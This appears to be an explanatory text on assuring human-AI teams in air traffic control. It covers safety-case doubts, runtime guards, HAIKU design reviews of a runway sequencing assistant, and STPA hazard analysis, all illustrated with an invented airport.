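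There is less practical guidance on the human side. In York's online guidance, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* singles out the handover of control and how aware of the situation a person has to be when it happens. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions* sets the objective of finding failures that arise between people and the system, but its practical guidance is listed as "To be determined". CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that current methods, including the US military's system safety standard, are inadequate for human-machine teams, and that none of them links a property of the whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify.

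That may be too strong. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, which came out of a project with NASA, describes a human operator and an autonomous co-pilot in one architectural model. It specifies the role of each, verifies that the team satisfies its safety properties, and separately verifies that the co-pilot meets its own requirements. This is the kind of link that CRUSER finds missing. But checking a model can show only what follows if the operator plays the specified role, so trials are needed to find out whether real operators do.

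Practitioners also see a gap. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a preprint from July 2026, compares assurance principles from three periods: human organisations from about 1980 to 2000, software from about 2000 to 2020, and AI since then. The researchers derived 20 precepts and found that some of the older ones about people apply more directly to AI than they did to software. They suggest this may help explain why people worry about accountability and human oversight when AI enters a safety-critical system. They presented their scheme to a workshop of experienced assurance practitioners, who identified critical gaps, particularly in data governance, explainability and human-autonomy teaming. The workshop tested face validity, meaning whether the scheme looks right to people who know the field. Its findings are reasonable evidence that practitioners lack guidance on teams,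 but they are not evidence that the precepts would make a team safer.

### Raising a doubt and settling it

Suppose the controllers at the invented airport reject all 59 planted bad orders in steady wind and accept 93% of the good ones (illustrative figures). These results support the claim about reliance in that condition. The safety team then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

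Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, calls these doubts challenges and classifies them by what they call into question. A *rebutting* challenge is a reason to think that the claim is false. If controllers at another airport with the same assistant accepted 9 of 20 bad orders, that result rebuts the claim. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. If the controllers knew that the trial contained planted errors, their perfect score shows little about how they would perform on an ordinary morning. Better evidence can remove an undercutting challenge, but a valid rebuttal requires a change to the system or the claim.

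In Hawkins's method, the developers challenge their own argument each time they divide a claim into smaller ones, before the evidence exists. They concentrate on doubts that could seriously threaten the case, since a long list of trivial ones would hide those that matter. They can respond to a challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in a particular item of evidence, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or plan to monitor for the problem in service.

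An insulin pump illustrates the choices. One challenge is that patients might modify the pump, which the developers rebut with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. Another is that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. This hazard was missing from the developers' list, so they add it, along with a new claim about it. A third is that people might not use the pump as the user's guide describes. Hawkins answers this with an operational argument: the guide defines correct use, users receive training, and independent auditors check what users do. The training records and audit reports won't exist until the pumps are in use. For a claim about reliance, the audit would be the most valuable, because training records can show that people took a course, but not that they reject wrong outputs.

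At the runway, the safety team can settle a doubt in one of three ways.

The team writes, "The controllers expected errors, so the trial overstates how many they catch." It attaches this doubt to the trial report, not to the claim, because the doubt is about the trial. It then runs new sessions with ordinary traffic and no hint that anything is wrong. If the controllers again reject all 59 bad orders, the team records the doubt as resolved and cites the new report.

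**The team can accept it as residual doubt if it gives reasons.** All the sessions took place during the day, and tired controllers may catch fewer errors at night. The airport handles about four movements an hour at night (illustrative), so departures rarely follow one another closely enough for the order to matter. A named manager accepts the doubt on those grounds until the first six months of night records are available. The entry also lists what would reopen it, such as an increase in night traffic.

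The claim covers changes of runway direction, and the assistant makes many more mistakes during them, but no session included one. The team therefore has no evidence on whether the claim holds in that condition, and no good reason to expect the daytime result to apply there. It records the gap as a finding, and somebody has to decide what to do about it.

Bloomfield and colleagues show how remaining doubts could reduce the confidence assigned to a claim. They call the method for combining doubts "very much a research topic", and assessors often just judge whether any significant doubt is left. A list of accepted doubts, with the reasons for accepting each one, is therefore more useful to a regulator than a single confidence figure. Hawkins also recommends keeping the resolved doubts in an optional separate view so that readers can see what the developers considered.

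### Marking trust as unsupported

While the finding about runway changes is open, the safety team has to mark the claim about reliance as unsupported. The claim may still be true, but nobody has shown that it is. The top claim depends on the claim about reliance, so it is also unsupported, and the regulator can't accept it as written.

A trial with changes of runway direction could supply the evidence. Until then, the airport could narrow the top claim by switching the assistant off for half an hour after every change. That removes the untested condition but makes the claim about working without the assistant more important, since controllers would work without it several times a week.

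The airport could also assume that the controllers catch no errors and ask whether the runway would still be safe enough. At illustrative rates of 1 bad order in 1,000 and 30 movements an hour, a dangerous order would go through about once in every 33 hours of busy traffic. No regulator would accept that, so the case depends heavily on the controllers catching errors.

Records of completed training, surveys showing that controllers like the assistant, and a 98% acceptance rate for last month's suggestions are easier to get, but none of them supports the claim. The acceptance rate could be 98% because the assistant is excellent and controllers check every suggestion, or because they have stopped checking.

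### Trusting the AI less

The airport could instead redesign the system so that less depends on either the AI or the controller. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers can't currently understand machine-learning components well enough to justify strong confidence in them. Their behaviour comes from a limited set of training examples, and their inner workings are opaque. Testing can't make up for this when failures would have serious consequences, because critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore surround the AI with *guards*, simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers can build some of these by conventional methods and assure them to a high standard.

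They contrast this with efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails. They describe the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, where a project's position depends on how much its assurance case relies on the AI's own good behaviour. They accept that some guards will need AI too. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, needs AI to perceive other vehicles, so it needs a simpler or different guard of its own.

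The runway is an easier case, because the spacing rule is a table of aircraft types and times. A short conventional program could check each suggestion against the table and block any that breaks the rule. Suppose this guard catches 99% of bad orders in tests (illustrative, like the other figures in this example). Then 1 order in 100,000 is bad and still reaches the controller as an ordinary suggestion. If the controller still catches 95% of those, 1 bad order gets through in every 2 million orders.

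That figure is valid only if the three layers fail independently, but the assistant, the guard and the controller's display all take the aircraft type from the same flight plan. If a tenth of the assistant's bad orders result from a wrong type in the plan, the guard will pass them and the controller will see nothing wrong. At least 1 order in 10,000 then gets through all three layers, 200 times the calculated rate. A second source for the aircraft type, such as the crew's own report, would improve safety more than a better guard that reads the same plan.

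The guard also changes the controller's job. At 30 movements an hour, a bad order would get past the guard and reach the controller about once in 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time shifts. Few people would stay alert for that, so the case should take little or no credit for the controller catching bad orders. The controller does need to respond when the guard blocks an order. Bloomfield and Rushby give a halted train as an example of a safe failure from which staff can recover. A blocked order is a safe failure only if the controller can devise another in time. If the guard often blocks good orders, controllers will learn to override it, and the case will need a claim about overrides.

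Guards work best where a simple rule separates right from wrong. No such rule exists for deciding whether a medical image shows cancer, so a design for that task leaves more to the physician. Claims about the physician's reliance therefore need stronger evidence.

### The charge of bias and paperwork

Some safety engineers doubt that assurance cases are worth writing. Much of the criticism goes back to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins recounts that the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. But the review also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

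Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the best-known case against the practice. Hawkins summarises the objections she shares with Haddon-Cave as confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork. An author who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. One who starts after the design is finished is under more pressure to reach that conclusion and has less chance to change anything.

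Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede in *Safety Cases* that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and point out that early research at York and Adelard called for the case to develop along with the system. This answers an objection to the method as its inventors intended it, but doesn't show that projects follow the advice, and the Nimrod project evidently did not.

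Habli and colleagues consider the evidence on whether safety cases improve safety to be weak. It consists largely of literature reviews, interviews in which practitioners assess their own work, and accounts of big projects, which they describe as little more than detailed anecdotes. The evidence for most other safety activities is also weak, so they would rather ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives. They outline a study of airborne software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. The researchers would first look for better understanding among the engineers and then for fewer safety events over five years. One of their hypotheses is that a clearer argument would make little difference to conventional wheel-brake software but would reduce safety events in an autonomous taxiing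 system. A controller working with a new AI assistant is closer to the taxiing system, but the reduction in safety events is still a hypothesis.

The method in Hawkins's 2025 paper responds directly to the charge of bias by making developers argue against their own case from the start, then adding independent review. This could plausibly work, but a weakness is that the same developers decide which doubts are significant enough to record. The method has so far been demonstrated only on the simplified insulin pump, and Hawkins leaves more complex examples and trials by independent developers to future work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins had warned that an example chosen merely for illustration can help explain a method but has no external validity. By that standard, nobody has yet shown that the method reduces bias.

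Whatever the answer, the runway's safety team can decide before the trial which results would refute the claim, and have somebody outside the project choose the planted errors. It can also count how many of the doubts it raised led to a change in the software, the display or the controllers' procedures. If none did, either the first design was unusually good or the team did not look hard enough, and an independent reviewer should find out which.

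## Reviewing the design with operators, step by step

The design review should come before the trial with planted errors because it needs only a mock-up and a few days, while the trial needs a working assistant, a simulator and many controllers.

HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation, developed a review procedure and tried it on a real control-tower tool. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure's three analyses: a long list of questions about the design, a diagram of what the operator and the machine do at each moment, and a search for events that could disrupt their work. They expect teams to move back and forth between the three as the design develops.

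### The tool under review

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), built for the single runway at Alicante Airport in Spain, does much the same job as the invented runway assistant. Each aircraft has an electronic strip on the tower controller's screen, and ISA numbers the strips to show the order in which the aircraft should use the runway. Suppose one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. If the third approaches faster than expected and leaves too small a gap for the take-off, ISA moves the third aircraft ahead of the second and gives a short reason.

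ISA has no buttons for accepting or rejecting a new order, as Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) explain in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. A controller who disagrees clicks on the departing aircraft and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA restores the old order. A controller who agrees follows the new one. If the controller does nothing, the strips blink for ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. The controller still has to clear every aircraft, so ISA can't move one by itself. But during those ten seconds, a controller who agrees and one who hasn't noticed the change behave the same way.

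Controllers have used the prototype in a realistic training simulator. It had not gone into operation at Alicante when Stroeve and colleagues published their paper in July 2026.

### Putting the team together

A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, leads the review. The other members are the design's owner, at least one operational user and at least one AI developer. The users should already have tried the tool in a simulation or mock-up. At the invented airport, the developer would know that the aircraft type comes from the flight plan and the controller would know how often flight plans are wrong, so they could find the hazard more easily together than alone.

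### Asking 160 questions

HAIKU started from an existing set of requirements for European air traffic management, which covers human capabilities, the interface, teamwork and the move into operation. The project added questions about trust, explanations and AI failure, which made 160 questions in nine areas. The team discusses each one and reaches one of four answers:

- The design satisfies the requirement.
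- The requirement is irrelevant to this design.
- It is too early to judge, so the team will return to the question when the design is more mature or in a trial.
- The design has to change.

Kirwan and colleagues regard the design changes as the justification for the whole exercise.

The team published its answers to ten questions about ISA's display. Six were "yes", one was "not applicable" and three were "Y/N", meaning they were not fully resolved. ISA's numbers are magenta to distinguish them from the rest of the screen, but nobody had tested their contrast and brightness, and the team had not decided whether ISA needed a sound. The team would have to wait for the next round of trials to check whether the alerts followed human factors guidance. On user-friendliness, the team noted that users liked several aspects but that more work was needed.

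Fatigue was marked "not applicable" on the grounds that ISA requires no sustained performance. The invented assistant runs for a whole shift, so its reviewers should not copy that answer.

The team also had reservations about some of its "yes" answers. For example, it answered yes when asked whether the display makes clear that a situation has been resolved, because the order changes and arrows appear on the strip. But it added that some participants in the first trials had missed the arrows. A stricter team would have recorded a design change, because ISA treats silence as acceptance, and a controller who misses an arrow could keep working from an order that is no longer on the screen.

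### Drawing who does what, and when

The second analysis produces an operations sequence diagram. It sets out, in order of time, what the operator thinks and does alongside what the AI calculates and does. Reviewers use it to find the moments when one needs information from the other, or when the two have different pictures of the situation. For the aircraft swap at the invented airport, a simplified version might look like this (all details are illustrative):

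| Moment | The assistant | The screen | The controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline replaces a large aircraft with a small one | Keeps the old type from the flight plan | Shows the old type | Has not heard about the swap |
| A heavy jet is about to depart | Calculates a 60-second gap for the aircraft behind it | Shows that aircraft as next to depart | Assumes that somebody has confirmed its type |
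| The controller accepts the order | Sends it to the approach controller | Shows the order as accepted | Prepares to clear the take-off |
| The small aircraft reaches the runway | Does nothing new | Does not change | May see from the window that the aircraft is small |

The second row shows where the display needs a warning. The calculation depends on the aircraft type, which nobody has confirmed, but the controller assumes someone has. The check in the last row, looking out of the window, is a poor one for a designer to rely on because it works badly at night and by then the controller may have only seconds to act.

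### Looking for what could disrupt the work

The third analysis looks for disturbances, and for ISA the published example uses a model called SHELL. The name stands for software, hardware, environment and "liveware", meaning people. "Software" here covers procedures and rules, not just computer programs. The team takes the steps in the sequence diagram and asks how each element could upset them. Kirwan and colleagues found that working from the diagram made it much less complicated to identify hazards. (HAIKU also used HAZOP and STPA, two other methods of hazard analysis.)

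The ISA team worked through four scenarios:

| Element | Scenario | Design need |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An aircraft speeds up and ISA changes the order. The controller either follows it or disagrees and chooses another. | ISA must adapt to the controller's actions, and the controller must stay aware of ISA's. |
| Hardware | The connection between ISA and the screen fails, so new orders don't reach the controller. | The link must be reliable, and the controller must always be able to see whether it is working. |
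| Environment | Unannounced flying-school aircraft appear on the radar without electronic strips. | ISA must fit strips into the order even when a controller has created them by hand. |
| Liveware | The order changes while one controller is taking over from another. | The handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA, and the new controller must be able to understand the order at once. |

The lost connection is the clearest way over-reliance could arise, because the screen keeps showing the last order it received, which looks just like a current one. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the interface in which the strips include the connection status. This supplies the missing information, but a trial would still have to cut the connection without warning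 and measure how long controllers take to notice.

The same interface offers explanations at four levels of detail. Controllers should be able to take in the overview in under five seconds and the immediate reason for a change in under ten. The data behind the change takes up to a minute, and a log of the whole session, for use after the shift, takes up to five minutes. The designers started with a six-level model and removed levels after controllers tried an early version. The 2024 review had already noted that users found some of the levels unclear.

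The flying-school scenario depends on local knowledge, because a developer who worked only from flight plans might never think of an aircraft that arrives without one. The handover scenario adds a controller who takes over halfway through and has not seen the order develop. An ordinary demonstration leaves this controller out.

Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus some preparation. If four people attend throughout, the three analyses take 12 to 60 working days of staff time, which is modest for a tool that controllers may use for years.

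### How the question set has changed

By 2025 the list had 165 questions in eight areas (Kirwan, 2025, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*), although the paper's counts for the separate areas add up to 167. The largest area, "sense-making", has 44 questions about whether people and the AI share a picture of the situation, whether the information is trustworthy, and whether operators can understand the AI's advice. Another 13 questions concern errors and failures. Reviewers now write a justification beside each answer, which makes a weak "yes" easier to spot.

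Several of the newer questions concern trust. One is whether operators have seen the AI give wrong advice during their training. Another is whether they have enough displays that the AI has not filtered to check the true state of the system for themselves. At the invented airport, such a display might show the aircraft type the crew reported next to the type in the flight plan.

Kirwan applied the set to ISA and two cockpit assistants. One of the cockpit assistants detects when a sudden event has startled a pilot flying alone, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The review of that tool raised 27 issues for the designers to change or test, including whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. Many questions about training and staffing had no answer yet because the tool was too early in development.

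Stroeve and colleagues make this kind of review part of a wider assessment of ten areas, including human factors, safety, security, liability and efficiency. Assessors rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence can't distinguish between two ratings, they record both, then either improve the assessment or redesign the system. The question list gives reviewers no comparable way to record uncertainty about a "yes".

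They also match methods to a nine-level scale of how ready a system is for its human users. Task analysis and reviews of user requirements suit levels 3 to 6, when the design is developing from early requirements to a realistic prototype. Simulations with operators suit levels 5 to 9. An airport about to put an assistant into service should therefore have simulation results as well as a completed question list. Results for HAIKU's own tools should be in the project's second validation report. *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's CORDIS catalogue of the project's output, lists that report among the deliverables.

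### When to use a different method

HAIKU's procedure needs a design to review. Before one exists, a better choice is the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The guide groups research on human-machine teams under ten themes, including predictability, directing attention and calibrated trust. It also provides an interview method called the Knowledge Audit, instructions for running sessions with users, and general requirements that engineers can adapt to what those users tell them. At the invented airport, an interviewer could ask controllers how they find out that a flight plan is wrong. The answer might lead to a requirement for a second source of information before anyone had drawn a screen. The guide is based on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, so a team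 working on a newer kind of AI should add HAIKU's questions about explanations and AI failure.

Once the screens exist in detail, an expert can compare them with written guidelines. The nuclear industry has long done this with NUREG-0700, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guideline* (1996). That edition has one volume on the review process and the guidelines, another that turns the guidelines into a checklist, and review software. It is meant to help reviewers find and resolve "human engineering discrepancies" that could affect plant safety. Because a guideline check doesn't take controllers away from their work, it is worth using for matters such as text size, colour and alarm layout, and worth repeating after each redesign. It could settle whether ISA's magenta has enough contrast, for example, but it wouldn't reveal that a legible strip shows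 the wrong aircraft type.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from another European project, offers a method for small companies that have no human factors specialist to lead a review. In its three phases, the company models the existing work, divides tasks between people and the machine, and assesses the risks of the proposed design. The method is meant to give 80% of the results at 20% of the cost, but this is a design goal, not a measured result. The document warns that the method will not ensure aviation safety on its own and that an entirely new system may need a modified version. The method could help a small supplier prepare for a full review of the runway assistant, but a regulator should not accept it as a replacement for that review.

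### Why a "yes" is weak evidence

A "yes" to a review question records what the reviewers believe about the design. Kirwan reports that a review with the 2025 question set took about a day. With 165 questions in an eight-hour day, reviewers have less than three minutes for each, which is enough time to state a judgment but not to test it.

The question on over-trust asked both whether people trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether anyone teaches them to recognise its malfunctions or bad judgment. The recorded answer was "yes" because the pilots and controllers knew that they were using prototypes. That reason will no longer apply once the tools go into service. According to the same entry, nobody had taught them to recognise faulty behaviour, so the answer to the second part should have been "no". Splitting such questions in two would prevent this mistake.

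Another question was whether the operator's workload leaves room to act ahead of events. For ISA the answer was again "yes", on the grounds that controllers expected it to help most when they were busy. But that is also when they have the least time to check its suggestions. The answer therefore supports a claim that ISA is useful under pressure, but it doesn't show that controllers will catch its mistakes then.

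Reviewers may also share the designers' assumptions, as when Boeing's engineers and test pilots agreed about repeated MCAS activations. The owner and the developers are on the review team, and the users have often helped to shape the tool. In ISA's case, the product owner was a tower supervisor, and Alicante's controllers supplied the constraints for the program that calculates the order. This makes the tool fit local practice, but few reviewers are then likely to question that practice. One remedy is to invite a controller from another airport who had no part in the design, and to have all members write down their answers before discussing them.

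Early mock-ups are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If 1 in 1,000 orders is dangerous, an illustrative rate, controllers who see 100 orders during the sessions have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. Problems can also go unnoticed in a simulator. ISA predicts landing times with a model trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, so its predictions may look better in a simulator than they would with real aircraft.

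SHELL partly makes up for this, because the team can imagine a failure instead of waiting for one. But the team can examine only the failures somebody thinks of. Kirwan points out that analysts still lack a good account of when particular kinds of AI will fail and how people and AI fail together.

The evidence for the procedure is also limited. Design teams found it useful and changed their designs, and the 27 issues show that it can find things to fix. But the published accounts come from people who helped to develop it. They also don't compare the problems it found with those found by another method or in later operation, so they don't show how many it missed.

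### Turning an answer into a finding

At the invented airport, the team asks whether users know which data sources the AI relies on, which is one of the questions in the 2025 set. The controller on the team says the AI gets the aircraft type from the airline on the day. The developer says it comes from the flight plan, which may be out of date. The answer is therefore "no", and the team records a finding.

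The finding should be specific enough for people to tell when the work is finished, so "Improve transparency" would be a useless entry. Reviewers should record that the controller can't see whether anyone has confirmed the aircraft type, and that the assistant may therefore suggest too short a gap behind a heavy jet. They should cite the second row of the sequence diagram and name the claim at risk, that the display marks every suggestion based on an unconfirmed type. They should also name the person who must decide what to do and include a test that could show the problem is still there after the change.

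The other answers also need follow-up. "Too early to judge" should come with a named person, a date and the trial that will settle the question, or it may stay open until the assistant is in service. "Irrelevant" needs a reason that a later reviewer can check, since a change in how controllers use the tool could make the question relevant again. When a team writes "yes, but some participants missed the arrows", the part after "but" should be recorded as a separate finding.

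## Analysing how operator and machine can fail together

The finding about unconfirmed aircraft types came from a disagreement between a controller and a developer. With a different controller on the review team, the two might have made the same mistake and agreed. A hazard analysis depends less on who takes part, because the analysts work through the commands in a system one at a time and ask how each could lead to harm.

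In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts mostly divide the system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. But an accident can happen while every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev aircraft that touched down so softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012 that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

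Leveson and Thomas use examples like this to introduce System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson, who developed the method, is a critic of safety cases, but an airport can still use STPA results as evidence in one.

### From losses to a map of who commands whom

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Sassofia's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), a set of training slides, defines a loss to include injury, property damage and a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. In the invented runway example, a small aircraft 60 seconds behind a heavy jet is in a hazardous state even when a crosswind blows the wake clear, because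 in still air the wake would remain. A second hazard is an aircraft on the runway when another needs to land there.

Over-reliance is not on this list, but STPA introduces it later as a reason why somebody gives an unsafe command. A "trust-related hazard" in an assurance case is therefore, in STPA's terms, part of what leads to a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The sequence diagram from the design review shows what happens when, while a control structure shows who can command whom and what each learns in return. STPA uses "controller" for any person, machine or organisation that gives commands. To avoid confusion with the people in the tower, "decision-maker" is used for that wider sense here. Each decision-maker has rules for choosing commands and a *process model*, which is its picture of whatever it is trying to control. For the runway,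 the structure might look like this (all details are illustrative):

| Decision-maker | Commands | Feedback | Assumption in its process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower manager | Switches the assistant on or off | Daily records, weather reports | The records show whether the assistant is working well |
| Assistant | Suggests an order; sends the accepted one to the approach controller | Flight plans, radar, wind, the tower controller's answer | The flight plan lists the right aircraft type |
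| Tower controller | Accepts, changes or rejects the order; clears aircraft | The screen, the window, the radio | Somebody has confirmed the type |
| Approach controller | Gives arriving aircraft speeds and headings | Radar, the accepted order | The order is still current |

The crew of the small aircraft knows the aircraft's type and can radio it to the tower, but the structure has no path from the crew to the assistant. The analysts can see that gap before they consider any accident.

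### Four ways to get one command wrong

In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the standard sentence for an unsafe control action: a decision-maker, the way the command goes wrong, the command itself and the context. There are four ways for it to go wrong. Applied to "the controller accepts the suggested sequence", they give:

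| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller does not accept a suggested hold when the next arrival is closing unusually fast |
| Given when unsafe | The controller accepts an order that puts a small aircraft 60 seconds behind a heavy jet |
| Too early or too late | The controller accepts an order after the traffic has changed, so that it no longer keeps the aircraft apart |
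| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because accepting is a single act; the analysts treat "withdraw the order" as a separate command |

The context is the most informative part of these sentences. Accepting a sequence is usually right, so a designer would learn nothing from "the controller accepts the sequence" alone.

A similar late acceptance appears in work on drones. Johnson, in *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, studied one operator who supervises several aircraft. In a related example that Kopeikin and colleagues use, the operator approves the software's plan when it no longer meets the mission's objectives, because the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. The approvals can arrive too late even if the operator is careful and the software is correct each time.

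### Two scenarios and the requirements they yield

In the fourth step, the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. They look for why the decision-maker would give the command and why a safe command might not take effect. A useful explanation shows why the command made sense to the person at the time. "The controller was careless" is a poor explanation because it gives the designer nothing to change.

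Take the second row of the table, the gap that the controller accepted on the morning of the aircraft swap. The suggestion looked like all the others, and confirming the type would have meant a radio call during a busy period. From this scenario the analysts derive a requirement: *if only the flight plan supports an aircraft's type, the assistant must use the longest gap that any type at this airport would need, and must show the controller why.*

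With this requirement in place, the gap is safe even if the controller suspects nothing. The requirement also keeps advice on the screen, which withholding the order would not. However, it reduces runway capacity. At an illustrative rate of 30 movements an hour, each movement has two minutes, so an unnecessary extra minute takes up half the time allotted to another movement.

The first row leads to under-reliance. After a week of pointless reshuffles, the controller rejects the hold because it looks the same on screen as a change that would save only a few seconds. The requirement here is that *the assistant must display a change that prevents a conflict differently from one that saves time, and must not suggest a time-saving change worth less than 30 seconds* (an illustrative limit).

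The two requirements can interfere with each other. Suppose a crew confirms its type late, and the assistant shortens the gap from 120 seconds to 60. This frees a minute, which is more than the 30-second limit, so the assistant may reshuffle the departures again. The fix for over-reliance would produce more of the reshuffles that caused under-reliance. Analysts should therefore check each new requirement against the scenarios they have already written. In this case, they could add that the assistant must not reorder taxiing aircraft just to save time.

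Writing scenarios like these takes some knowledge of how people think and work. In the thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) warns that analysts without training in human factors may miss unsafe interactions, and that engineers often think they can spot such flaws simply because they are human. Harrington proposes scenario templates based on research into human behaviour and demonstrates them on the US system for over-the-counter laboratory tests. The templates cover managers and organisations as well as operators. At the airport, they could help an analyst ask why the tower manager might leave the assistant on as fog rolls in.

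### HAZOP and the causes behind the operator

Like STPA, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a systematic way to look for hazards, and the HAIKU project also used it. A team states what should happen at each point in a design, then applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "other than" to find deviations. The deviation "aircraft type other than the one listed" would lead the team directly to the aircraft swap. HAZOP is less suited to the second scenario, because no single reshuffle deviates from the design and the harm comes from how a week of reshuffles affects the controller's expectations.

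Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, along with many more, and cost less. They promote the method, and the presentations they cite come from MIT's own STPA workshops, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Finding more scenarios is also an imperfect measure, since many of them may be very unlikely. A small airport whose engineers already know HAZOP could reasonably compromise by using HAZOP for data and equipment and STPA for commands between people and machines.

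*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) combines STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The ships in the study have a small crew on board and operators who can control them from a centre on land. Five experts helped to identify the hazards, unsafe commands and causes in a control structure with 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback.

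They illustrate the combination with an operator who sends a collision-avoidance command too late, and trace the delay back through the four levels of HFACS. The first level is the unsafe act, a lapse in decision-making. At the second, the operator has a poor picture of the situation because the screen is cluttered and shows too much information. At the third, simulator training is inadequate and supervisors monitor workload too little. At the fourth, the organisation puts throughput ahead of control-centre design and fatigue management.

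This widens the choice of remedies, from a clearer screen to a different staffing policy. But the example is hypothetical, and analysts may name an organisational cause just because the classification has a category for one. In a real analysis, they would need rosters, budgets or interviews to show that management had contributed.

Zhang and colleagues think STPA alone is limited in dealing with cognitive and organisational causes. Harrington considers it well suited to analysing people, because its decision-maker, with a process model and feedback, resembles how psychologists describe human information processing. Harrington thinks the weakness lies in the analysts' expertise. In practice, both add prompts about people to STPA's fourth step, and the airport's team could try either set.

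### Commands that are unsafe only in combination

Ordinary STPA examines unsafe commands one decision-maker at a time. Suppose an arrival is closing on a departure, and either the tower controller can hold the departure or the approach controller can slow the arrival to keep them apart. If both act, the runway is empty for a while. If neither acts, the two aircraft reach the runway at the same time. "The tower controller does not hold the departure" is dangerous only when the approach controller doesn't slow the arrival. An analyst could include that condition in the statement's context, but would have to think of it first.

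STPA-Teaming, an extension of STPA that Kopeikin developed at MIT and describes in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, systematically generates combinations of the decision-makers' commands. If two decision-makers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With three decision-makers and three commands each, there are 2⁹ = 512. Kopeikin and colleagues also list eight combinations of timing, such as one decision-maker starting a command before the other has ended a different one. Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level, so that analysts can discard the harmless groups and refine the dangerous ones.

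The analysts look for four kinds of trouble with authority, all of which could occur at the runway:

- In a *gap*, nobody gives a necessary command. The tower controller leaves the spacing to the approach controller, who leaves it to the tower.
- In an *overlap*, two decision-makers give commands that conflict. The tower controller changes the order by radio while the assistant is still sending the old one.
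- In a *transfer*, authority moves and something gets lost. A controller accepts an order just before the end of a shift, and the next one doesn't know why.
- In a *mismatch*, one decision-maker carries out a task and another answers for the result. The assistant calculates the gap, but the controller answers for it.

The extension is based on a description of how decision-makers can be connected, with seven structural dimensions: whether they are people or machines, who supervises whom, whether their intentions are cooperative or adversarial, how widely they are connected, how they exchange information, how fixed their roles are, and whether their designers developed them together. The last is easy to overlook. If the assistant and the approach controller's display came from different suppliers, the suppliers might define "accepted" differently.

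Nine dynamics describe what can happen within such a structure. The table puts them in plain words and gives a question for the runway.

| Dynamic | What happens | Question for the invented airport |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Decision-makers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | Do the assistant and the controller assume the same aircraft type? |
| Lateral coordination | Decision-makers coordinate directly with each other | How do tower and approach agree on who will create a gap? |
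| Mutually closing control loops | Each supplies part of the control that a process needs | What happens if the tower holds a departure but the arrival doesn't slow down? |
| Shared authority | More than one can give the same command | Can both the assistant and the tower controller send approach a new order? |
| Transfer of authority | One hands a task to another | Who is in charge of an accepted order during a change of shift? |
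| Dynamic authority | What each may do changes during operation | What may the assistant still do when visibility falls below 5 km? |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate can change places | Who decides the order when an aircraft declares an emergency? |
| Dynamic membership | Decision-makers join or leave | Does a second tower controller see the orders that the first one accepted? |
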